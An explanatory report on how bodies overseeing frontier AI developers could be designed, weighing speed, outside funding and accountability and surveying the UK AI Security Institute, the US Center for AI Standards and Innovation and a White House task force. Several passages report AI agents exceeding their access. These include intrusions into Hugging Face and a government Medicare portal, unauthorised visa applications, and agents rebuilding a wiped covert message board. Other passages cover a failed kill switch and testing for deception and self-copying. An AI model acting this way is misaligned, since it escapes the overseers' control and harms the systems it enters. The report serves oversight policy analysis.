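# How to design bodies that oversee frontier AI developers: speed, outside funding and accountability

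## What do bodies that oversee frontier AI developers do?

A frontier developer is a company, such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. An oversight body is any organisation outside such a company that sets standards for it, tests its models, inspects it, investigates it or can restrict what it does. Some belong to governments, others are private, and a few have never operated.

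The United States has not yet settled who outside the companies should oversee frontier AI developers. On 3 December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI) met members of a White House task force and set deadlines for commitments in a voluntary accord from September. According to the White House statement summarised by CNA (2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team, both of which will monitor the safety of its models. The companies also committed to setting minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports the news site Semafor's view that the meeting adds weight to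 the accord, which remains nonbinding.

### Six tasks

Oversight consists of six tasks: writing standards, testing models, inspecting companies, approving auditors, investigating incidents, and stopping a training run or release. These tasks require quite different powers. Anyone can publish a standard, but a body can halt a training run only with legal authority or the developer's consent.

A standard sets out what a developer must do or show, and how others can check that it did. For example, a standard could bar the sale of a model until testers have tried and failed to get instructions for a biological weapon out of it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital and emerging technologies, wants minimum standards for AI testing that resemble those of accounting, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*. Accountants, however,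 largely agree on how to measure what they audit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that frontier AI has no settled science of assessment: tests no longer distinguish between models once they reach the top scores, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate means little if the system changes the next day. Standards will therefore need to be rewritten repeatedly. Under the December promises, the companies start by writing their own standards.

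Testers give a model tasks and record what it does. They might ask it to break into a mock computer network, or check whether its safeguards work in languages other than English, as Singapore's AI Safety Institute does. In a black-box test, the tester only types inputs and reads outputs. In a white-box test, the tester can also examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box tests fall between the two. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues suggest in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that private firms under public oversight may do black-box tests more efficiently, but want public bodies directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests that are critical to safety. Pre-release access lets testers find dangers while the developer can still hold the model back. In Britain, developers grant this access voluntarily, and in September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's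 AI Security Institute before release. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls this a first for a major model.

An inspector examines the company rather than the model, checking who can copy the model's files, whether staff who raise an alarm reach anyone with authority, and whether the safety tests that the company reports took place. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. The newspaper relied on company emails, which an inspector might have found but no test of a model would reveal. One way to get this kind of access is through an embedded evaluator, an outsider who has lasting access to a developer, close to that of an employee.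 Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay that called for slower development.

If private auditors check developers, someone has to decide who qualifies as an auditor. Here, an auditor checks a developer's controls and claims against a stated standard, while an evaluator tests what a model can do and how it behaves. In American telecommunications, for example, Stein and colleagues report that private auditors collect and judge the security evidence on radio devices, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Gill wants independent AI auditors to be certified too. The December promises set a date for hiring an auditor but, according to CNA's summary, don't require the auditor to hold any qualification.

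When something has gone wrong, an investigator establishes what happened, if necessary from evidence that the company would prefer to withhold, and tells others who face the same danger. Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics in June. Fladgate's bulletin also relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds, so for now the companies mostly do the investigating themselves. The White House task force has taken on a little of this work. According to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with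 a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has since told the laboratories to report incidents. An investigator would also need the logs, because the company still writes the account when it has a duty to report.

The power to stop a developer is the strongest of the six, and in the best-known cases of 2026 the companies used it on themselves. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after internal tests. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and his legislative proposals include a government power to block unsafe models. California's governor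 has ordered work on a "kill switch" for rogue models.

An overseer can stop a release more easily than a training run, because a release is a public event with a date. Training happens in private, so an overseer can halt it only if someone tells it that training is under way. This is one reason Amodei's list also includes risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The authority to stop a model also depends on shutdown mechanisms that work. In an incident on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

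Not every task needs a public body. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. They split each audit into three steps: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, where checking a firm's claims was expensive, where the risk was uncertain and where any harm would fall on outsiders. In aviation, they take a large part in all three steps. Stein and colleagues find the same conditions in the most critical tests of advanced AI, so they recommend direct public involvement there. They see more room for private auditors in checks on governance and security, where other industries have established methods. The comparison does not measure whether the audits worked, so it is better evidence of how governments have chosen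 to divide the work than of which arrangements keep people safe.

### Four families of body

Four kinds of organisation do these tasks or propose to. They differ in who creates them, who funds them and, above all, what they can make a developer do.

| Family | Who creates it | Who pays | What it can compel | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | A government, as a technical unit inside the administration | The general government budget | Usually nothing; developers grant access by choice | UK AI Security Institute |
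| Statutory regulator | A legislature, through a law that sets its duties and powers | The general budget, fees or levies, as the law provides | Whatever the law lists, typically documents, access and corrections, with fines for refusal | EU AI Office |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The firms in an industry, usually under a government supervisor | The member firms | Compliance with its rules, on pain of fines or expulsion | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (proposed) |
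| Nonprofit or commercial evaluator | Private founders | Donors or clients | Nothing beyond what a developer agrees to by contract | METR, a US nonprofit that tests frontier models |

The standard American example of a self-regulatory organisation (third row) is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used FINRA as his model when he proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. OpenAI said in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's name and also identifies FINRA as the model. But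 the three companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, people familiar with the plan told The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Without a government supervisor, the body would be a different kind of institution from FINRA, and its members could leave when a rule became expensive unless a law or contract prevented them.

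The White House task force, called Super Intelligence Force, fits none of the rows well. It is part of the government, but it is a committee of senior officials rather than a laboratory that tests models. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The accord gives it no means of enforcement. Duball found that the White House had announced none, and President Trump called the promises "morally binding". But the task force's chairmen run agencies with legal powers, which may influence the companies more than the accord they signed.

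Federal oversight of frontier AI developers in the United States has usually depended on the developers' consent under two presidents. Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024). In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models because he disliked the text, and said that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) describes the order as a voluntary collaboration with the developers. He signed it in June without a ceremony. The order is titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", and one of its stated goals is to reduce burdensome regulation (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026).

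### Money, accountability and independence

Outside funding is money from sources other than the general government budget. It includes philanthropy, gifts and industry payments, which are either levies or user fees. A levy is a compulsory payment by all firms in an industry, set by a formula. For example, every frontier developer might pay a fixed share of what it spends on computing. A user fee pays for a particular service, such as the review of one new model. Unlike a fee for model reviews, a levy gives the overseer income even in a year when no one releases a model.

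Proposals differ on what industry money should fund. Stein and colleagues recommend funding government institutes and outside auditors through a mix of public budget and industry fees. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that money from AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, and that none of it fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. A company that publishes a safety report has explained itself, but it is accountable only if someone can also demand answers and punish bad ones. Developers should answer to an overseer, and the overseer should answer to somebody too, since it may hold trade secrets and the power to delay a product worth billions. A government institute answers to ministers and, through them, to a legislature. A commercial auditor answers first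 to the client that hired it. The board committees in the December promises can question and dismiss a company's managers, but that makes the managers accountable only to their own company.

Independence from industry means freedom from control by the firms overseen. Its loss is usually called capture, in which an overseer drifts towards serving those firms' interests. Stein and colleagues sort auditors into those inside the developer, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of it, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups. Under this classification, an auditor whom a company hires to meet the 31 December deadline is external but not independent.

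A body is independent of government if the government of the day does not control it. The need for this independence was clear in May, when the terms of federal review changed because President Trump disliked a draft order and held it back. Britain's AI Security Institute also has close ties to government, though the problem there is milder. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would both help lead the institute and advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Such ties can speed warnings to the people who must act on them, but they also make it harder for the institute to contradict those people in public. A parliamentary committee on human rights has asked for the institute to be given a legal footing and for an independent oversight body to be created as well. Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may also be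 unwilling to accept a body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

A body can be independent of government without being independent of developers, and vice versa. A government institute funded from the general budget doesn't depend on developers for money, but a minister can redirect it or close it. The planned Standards Authority would be free of ministers but would belong to the firms. A nonprofit funded by philanthropy may be free of both and still need developers to give it access to their models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies now grant that access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The developer therefore decides what such an evaluator sees, even if the evaluator can say what it likes about it.

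### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- April 2023: UK Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce
- July 2023: first White House voluntary commitments
- November 2023: UK AI Safety Institute; US AI Safety Institute
- January 2024: EU AI Office
- July 2024: Apple joins the White House commitments
- February 2025: UK institute renamed the AI Security Institute
- June 2025: US institute renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation
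- 2 June 2026: US executive order on advanced AI
- 14 July 2026: Hassabis proposal for a Frontier AI Standards Body
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms work on a standards body with Anthropic and Google
- 18 September 2026: California executive order on AI oversight
- 29 September 2026: White House accord with six companies
- 4 October 2026: Super Intelligence Force
- Mid-October 2026: the task force's charter, which Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported
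- 30 November 2026: Amodei's principles for AI legislation
- 3 December 2026: first deadlines under the accord

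## Why might speed, outside money and accountability conflict?

An overseer that has to explain its decisions, hear objections and defend itself on appeal will usually act later than one that doesn't. Outside money can help it hire staff and buy computers sooner than a government budget would, but then it depends on whoever pays. How badly these aims conflict depends on what the overseer is trying to do quickly. For example, a public consultation may delay a new rule by a year without delaying tests of a model.

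### Five clocks

An oversight body's speed has at least five parts: the time it takes to set up the body, hire its staff, change a rule, complete a test and order an emergency stop. A body can be fast at one of these and slow at another.

Governments can set up an oversight body quickly when a president or prime minister can act alone. The Super Intelligence Force appeared five days after the White House accord, and Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which dates from April 2023, had become the AI Safety Institute by November. Both were created without new legislation, so neither came with new legal powers over developers.

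Hiring people to test AI models is harder than hiring financial accountants. Stein and colleagues used advertised pay to gauge how scarce an auditor's skills are. In 2024, average pay on two job sites was $150,000 and $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer, compared with $85,000 and $95,000 for a financial accountant. A government salary that attracts good accountants may therefore be too low to fill posts in model testing.

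Changing a rule is usually the slowest of the five, and US federal agencies commonly need years to do it. Tests take weeks or months. Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists from developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how long each part of an AI audit takes. The specialists estimated one week for automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They estimated about a month for adversarial tests, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously, and one to four months for a review of the training data.

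An emergency stop can take minutes, though OpenAI needed more than two hours in September when its automated kill switch failed. Learning that a stop is necessary may take far longer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI then wiped the message board that its agents had used to communicate, and the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. An overseer with the power to halt a model within an hour would still have acted two months after the engineers first noticed the traffic.

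### Answering to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, here the overseer, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor gives reasons, the forum questions and judges them, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine or the reversal of a decision, or informal, such as publicity that ends a career. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister in charge.

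Bovens holds that accountability requires possible consequences for the actor, whether or not anyone imposes them. Without that possibility, the actor is merely passing on information, so he doesn't count transparency as accountability. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same test to developers' own records of who approved a model. They argue that naming the person responsible achieves nothing unless the record can lead to a correction or a penalty.

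Bovens also doesn't count consultation as accountability, because consultation happens before a decision and accountability comes afterwards. A hearing held after an emergency stop doesn't slow the stop, but requiring one beforehand could delay the stop until it is useless.

The table sets the three parts of his account against the five clocks. The entries are estimates of what typical procedures do.

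| Clock | Giving reasons | Being questioned | Facing consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the body | Little delay, since a minister can publish a mandate in a day | Long delay if a legislature has to debate the plan first | Long delay if a law has to create appeals and powers of dismissal |
| Hiring | Little delay | Some delay if outsiders check candidates for conflicts of interest | Little direct delay, but limits on later industry jobs may deter applicants |
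| Changing a rule | Months of analysis | Months or years of comments, replies and reviews | Further delay if a court suspends the rule |
| Completing a test | Days to write up the results | Delay only if the developer can dispute results before they count | None, if penalties for bad testing come later |
| Ordering an emergency stop | Almost none, since a short written order will do | None if the hearing follows the stop | None if the stop holds during an appeal |

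The conflict arises mostly in setting up the body and changing its rules. Tests and emergency stops can stay fast under strong accountability, as long as the review comes afterwards. Some arrangements are designed this way, such as stop orders that lapse unless a court or board confirms them.

The table leaves out how officials act because they expect to answer for their decisions later. Bovens notes that accountability also works through prevention and anticipation. An official may hesitate for days over an order that takes a minute to sign if they fear blame for stopping a safe model, or sign too readily if they fear blame for letting a dangerous one through. The first fear is probably stronger, because a developer knows at once what a mistaken stop has cost it and can afford lawyers, while people later harmed by a missed danger may never learn that an overseer had the chance to prevent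 it.

### Seven weeks, 30 days and four years

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Release dates already give a rough idea of the time to build. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any gain as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so clear advances come somewhat less often.

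Suppose an overseer has 30 days to review each new leading model, and a model typically leads for 49 days. If the review starts on release day, the public will have used the model for a month by the time it ends, and the model will typically have 19 days left in the lead. Reviewing the model before release avoids that exposure but delays the developer by 30 days. A company that waits alone could lose most of its lead to a rival that doesn't. If every company waits 30 days, the order of releases stays the same and each loses much less. A review of this length is therefore easier to sustain if all developers are required to undergo it than if one does so voluntarily.

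Federal rules can take years to complete. The usual figures come from *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined 16 important rules from four agencies and found that they took about four years on average, with the fastest taking about one year and the slowest nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample didn't represent all agencies or all rules, and the agencies had kept little data on their time and costs.

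Other estimates of how long rulemaking takes are lower. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking*, which covers 76 significant rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a median of two and a half years from formal start to final rule. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours stronger regulation, gives an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, but 3.8 years for those finished in 2016. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found a median of 13 months and argues that long delays are a problem at particular agencies. In its data, the workplace safety agency issued only four rules, which took a decade on average from proposal to completion.

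| Process | Time | Number of seven-week leads in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Model review in the example | 30 days | 0.6 |
| Median rule, Cato Institute | 13 months | 8 |
| Average economically significant rule, Public Citizen | 2.4 years | 18 |
| Median significant FAA rule, GAO | 2.5 years | 19 |
| Average of 16 rules, GAO | 4 years | 30 |

Even on Cato's figure, the leading model would change about eight times while an agency wrote one rule. Rules can still be useful, because a good rule needn't change with every model. A duty to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons could last for years, but a rule that names a particular benchmark, or sets a pass mark on it, could be out of date before it takes effect.

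It is less clear that accountability causes the delay. An agency decides whether to act, drafts and publishes a proposal, collects and answers comments, and publishes the final rule. Most must also send important drafts to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which generally has 90 days to review them. Edolphus Towns (2009), who chaired the House oversight committee, pointed out in a letter to the White House budget director that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the only agency in GAO's sample exempt from this review, took about a year per rule. The Environmental Protection Agency took five and a half years and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seven.

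The White House review can't explain a gap of that size. Reviews of the proposal and the final rule, at 90 days each, add six months. Informal discussions beforehand may add more, and officials told GAO that rules under review need extra time. But GAO looked at only four rules from each agency, and a rule about what companies tell investors may need less science than one about drugs or air pollution. Times also differed by subject within the Department of Transportation, where requirements for human space flight, a young industry, took just under two years and safety rules for air tours took five.

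Much of the delay also comes before the formal process begins. The FAA took at least five years to start work on a quarter of the rules Congress had ordered and a third of those accident investigators had recommended. The safeguards in the rulemaking procedure did not cause that wait. More accountability might have shortened it, if someone had been able to question and punish the agency over its inaction.

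Agencies can go faster by skipping the proposal, but the public then loses the chance to comment before the rule is final. In a separate review, GAO studied 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a proposal. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of them when they published the final rule, but never responded or followed up on 26 of those. When agencies did respond to comments, they often improved the rule. Reviews inside government also change rules, and can make them less strict. White House reviewers changed ten of the 12 draft rules they saw from GAO's sample of 16, and one change cut the time that makers of dietary supplements had to keep reserve samples from three years to two.

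An agency that is slow to make rules can still decide many individual cases under the rules it already has. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. Rost turned Bovens's account of accountability into three tests (information, debate and judgement) and rated the FDA's regime strong. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, and the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions and reports of harm, and can recall a device. The rating is one analyst's opinion and mainly concerns how manufacturers answer to the FDA, rather than how the FDA answers to others. Most of the devices are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess, and none uses generative AI.

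### How money enters

Legislatures usually vote on budgets once a year and can cut what they granted the year before, whereas a donor or a developer can agree to pay within days. Public bodies also tend to hire and buy under fixed procedures. Stein and colleagues describe the resources of public bodies and of auditors appointed by government tender as inflexible, while auditors chosen by companies can expand and contract with demand.

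Outside money can speed up hiring and testing, and it can help a private body start operating. It does little to speed up a rule that is waiting for public comment or an emergency stop that nobody has the legal power to order.

Whoever pays an overseer can also become a forum in Bovens's sense, even if nobody intended it. A developer that hires its own auditor can ask for explanations and choose another auditor next year, which is a serious consequence for a small firm. Stein and colleagues expect such auditors to be lenient because they want to be rehired, and experiments on auditors' pay have tested how much this matters. Donors have similar power over a nonprofit, even if they use it only to favour some research topics over others. A publicly funded institute may also go easy on a minister's favourite project, because the government funds it.

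A levy makes developers pay, but the frontier industry has few companies to share the cost. Stein and colleagues assume a market of six firms, two with a quarter of sales each and four with an eighth each. If a levy were proportional to sales, the two largest firms would each supply a quarter of the overseer's income. They could lobby to change the formula, and if either failed, the overseer would lose a large source of income. A levy also makes the overseer less dependent on the legislature, which protects it from sudden cuts but removes the legislature's simplest way to punish bad work.

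Oversight would cost little by the industry's standards. An overseer with 500 testers on the $182,000 salary mentioned earlier would spend about $91 million a year on their pay, not counting computing, offices and other staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. Developers can easily afford to fund oversight, but it is harder to settle what influence they get in return.

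### Nine auditing regimes and what they imply for AI

The staff and money a public overseer needs depend on how much of the work it does itself. Stein and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to settle this by comparing nine regimes in other industries. Eight are American, and the ninth is the European Union's system for auditing large online platforms.

They scored each industry as low, medium or high on several factors, using whatever public figures they could find. For the uncertainty of the risk, they used the length of the technical standards and the share still in draft. For harm to third parties, they used Britain's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies with their likelihood and impact. They judged the cost of verification by how invasive the tests were, so a trial under real conditions scored higher than a simulation. They judged the sensitivity of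 information by the strictest official secrecy rules that applied. For market concentration, they used the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Their assumed AI market scores 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, above the 1,000 they count as high. They also scored public attention to the risk and the scarcity of skills.

The table's average score covers all these factors and runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The last column shows how many audit staff a public body would need to oversee a $25 billion industry if it had the same number of audit staff per dollar of revenue as each regime. That is the estimated size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

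| Regime | Average score | Public body's part in audits | Public audit staff | Staff scaled to AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | Develops, collects and judges | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | Develops, collects and judges | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | Develops, collects and judges | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | Develops, collects and judges | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
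| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 1.86 | Two of the three steps | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Develops standards | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | Develops standards | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Develops standards | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Develops standards | Under 30 | Under 30 |

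Public bodies do more where the scores are higher. Stein and colleagues give frontier AI a range from 1.7, close to credit ratings, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity, because people disagree about how severe its risks are. The comparison therefore suggests that if AI turns out to be as dangerous and as hard to check as nuclear power or aviation, governments that follow precedent will audit it directly.

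The procedure derived from the nine cases has three steps. A government first asks whether an audit is critical, meaning that the risk is high or uncertain, the checks are costly or the information is sensitive. If so, a public body or auditors it appoints should do the work. The government then asks who has, or could quickly build, the staff, skills and access, since officials may not be able to handle a large number of audits. Finally, it assigns each audit to suitable auditors. Auditors chosen by the developer are suitable only where the risk is well understood and the tests are standardized.

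For AI, they expect developers, private auditors and public bodies to help develop the methods, and developers to help collect evidence for every kind of audit. Private auditors could both collect and judge the evidence in governance checks, most security audits and standard benchmarks. A public body would accredit these auditors and penalise poor work. Licensing private verifiers would take this idea further. In critical adversarial tests, public bodies or experts they appoint should collect and judge the evidence, perhaps in a joint team with senior staff from the developer. Studies of how a model affects its users and society lack standard methods, which also favours independent auditors. These auditors might need anonymised data on how people use the model.

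Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of audit staff if AI remains critical and concentrated. Many should be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of the FDA's audit teams. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough. They often divided a department's staff equally among its listed tasks. Their nuclear figure is high because they divided a few dozen officials by the small market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants rather than by the nuclear power industry's revenue. For company accounts, they counted two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission who deal with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but left out the board's own inspectors. Scaling staff by revenue is also doubtful, because a company can double its sales without releasing more models.

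The study's wider limits matter more. Nine cases can show that risk and public involvement are associated, but not that one causes the other, and history and politics also shaped each regime. The comparison also leaves out how well the audits worked, so a government that took over aviation checks after a crash and did them badly would still count as an example of public auditing under high risk.

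The number of AI developers is a poor guide to how many tests public bodies would have to run. Stein and colleagues thought that public bodies might manage the critical tests because few companies could afford to train a leading model. That was reasonable in 2024, but it may not fit the pace of 2026. Epoch's data show that Meta, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI all released new models between 8 and 23 April 2026. If each model had undergone a 30-day review starting at release, all four reviews would have overlapped for about two weeks.

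The specialists whom Stein and colleagues surveyed expected that, if AI proved critical, expert adversarial testing of one model would soon take 10 to 100 people for a month. They gave the same range for more elaborate tests of whether a model deceives its testers or can copy itself. Together, the tests would take 20 to 200 people per model, or 80 to 800 for the four models of April. The range is wide and rests on 11 people's answers, but it is consistent with the estimate of hundreds of staff. An overseer would need these people in the busiest month but might not have enough work for them in a quiet one. Stein and colleagues suggest a reserve of accredited outside experts under contracts agreed in advance, which looks more important now than in 2024.

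Which models an overseer reviews matters as much as how many staff it has. Of the four companies, only OpenAI reached the top of Epoch's index that month, so an overseer that reviewed only new leaders would have had one company's release to check instead of four. But a model can rank below the leader overall and still be better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. A sensible compromise would be to give every model a short screening test and fully review those that show something new.

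The schedule is also tighter than a 30-day review suggests. The specialists allowed a month to collect evidence from adversarial tests and up to another month to judge it. Done in sequence, these steps could take two months, longer than the median seven weeks a model stays at the top. To finish sooner, testers would have to prepare their methods before a model arrives, start testing before its release, and judge results as they come in.

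Faster releases don't weaken the case for having public bodies run the most sensitive tests, because they make the risks no better understood and the information no less sensitive. In aviation and health care, public bodies used years of access to develop standard methods, and private auditors later took over some of the work. AI testing hasn't reached that stage. Officials in the critical regimes that Stein and colleagues studied can demand information whenever they want it, but Britain's AI Security Institute can't, so more staff would not have given it access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

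## How fast can government institutes act without a law behind them?

Britain and the United States both set up institutes by executive decision. The institutes were testing models while legislatures were still discussing what a frontier AI law might contain. But a leader can also change or bypass such a body quickly, and both governments did so in 2025 and 2026.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

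Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce needed no bill, because a British minister can set up a unit inside a department and fund it from the department's budget. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and reported directly to the prime minister. By November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the taskforce had become a permanent institute.

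Hiring took longer. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the institute had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce was announced. The institute planned to open an office in San Francisco that summer, partly to recruit technical staff from the area, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

To compete for these people, the institute adds an allowance for technical skills to an ordinary civil service salary. In 2024 and 2025 it advertised up to £145,000 a year for the most senior technical posts, with more than half coming from the allowance. That was roughly $185,000, close to the average advertised pay of an American deep-learning engineer. Leading laboratories pay senior researchers far more, so money alone can't explain why Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, or why Leung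 came from OpenAI.

By the end of 2025, the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding, and it had tested more than 30 models. Most of its money comes from the general budget, but it also raises some from outside partners.

The institute published its first test results in May 2024, six months after the summit. Its staff had tested five publicly available models on cyber security, biology and chemistry, the ability to act without supervision, and the strength of their safeguards. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but none could complete longer, more complex tasks without a person overseeing them. The institute didn't name the models, so readers couldn't tell which company's safeguards were weakest.

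The government changed the institute's purpose with only an announcement. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament had no vote on the change because it had never set the original purpose. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had promised a law to make the developers' testing agreements binding and to separate the institute from ministers. In 2026 Parliament's human rights committee was still asking for the institute to be given a legal footing.

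### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute began just as quickly but with much less money. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, about an eighth of the British institute's later annual funding.

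In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. Within three months the institute had published the results of a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. It ran the test with its British counterpart, and sharing the work was part of the reason a small body could do this.

Biden's order had also imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. The institute continued to operate, but in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. It would still test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign models and represent American interests against what the department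 considered unnecessary foreign regulation.

A bipartisan Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, would have written the institute into law. A Senate committee approved the bill, but Congress never passed it, so Lutnick could change the institute without Congress having to amend a statute.

The center's testing changed less than its mission. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the center had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which together could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. The company said it fixed them within one business day. A regulator with the power to order repairs could hardly have gotten the flaws fixed sooner, although a company has its own reasons to fix flaws that attackers could use against its customers.

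### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest American body, the Super Intelligence Force, has no laboratory. President Trump announced it on social media on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. Clayton's background is in law and finance rather than AI, and he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

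The Force coordinates federal work on AI, and its remit is both to keep America ahead and to protect Americans' interests. These aims could conflict when a safety measure delays an American company. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." The Force must consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. Stan counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027.

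The Force began giving instructions before it had a charter. On 9 October, five days after its creation, it said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Michael is to build the reporting system, which should warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

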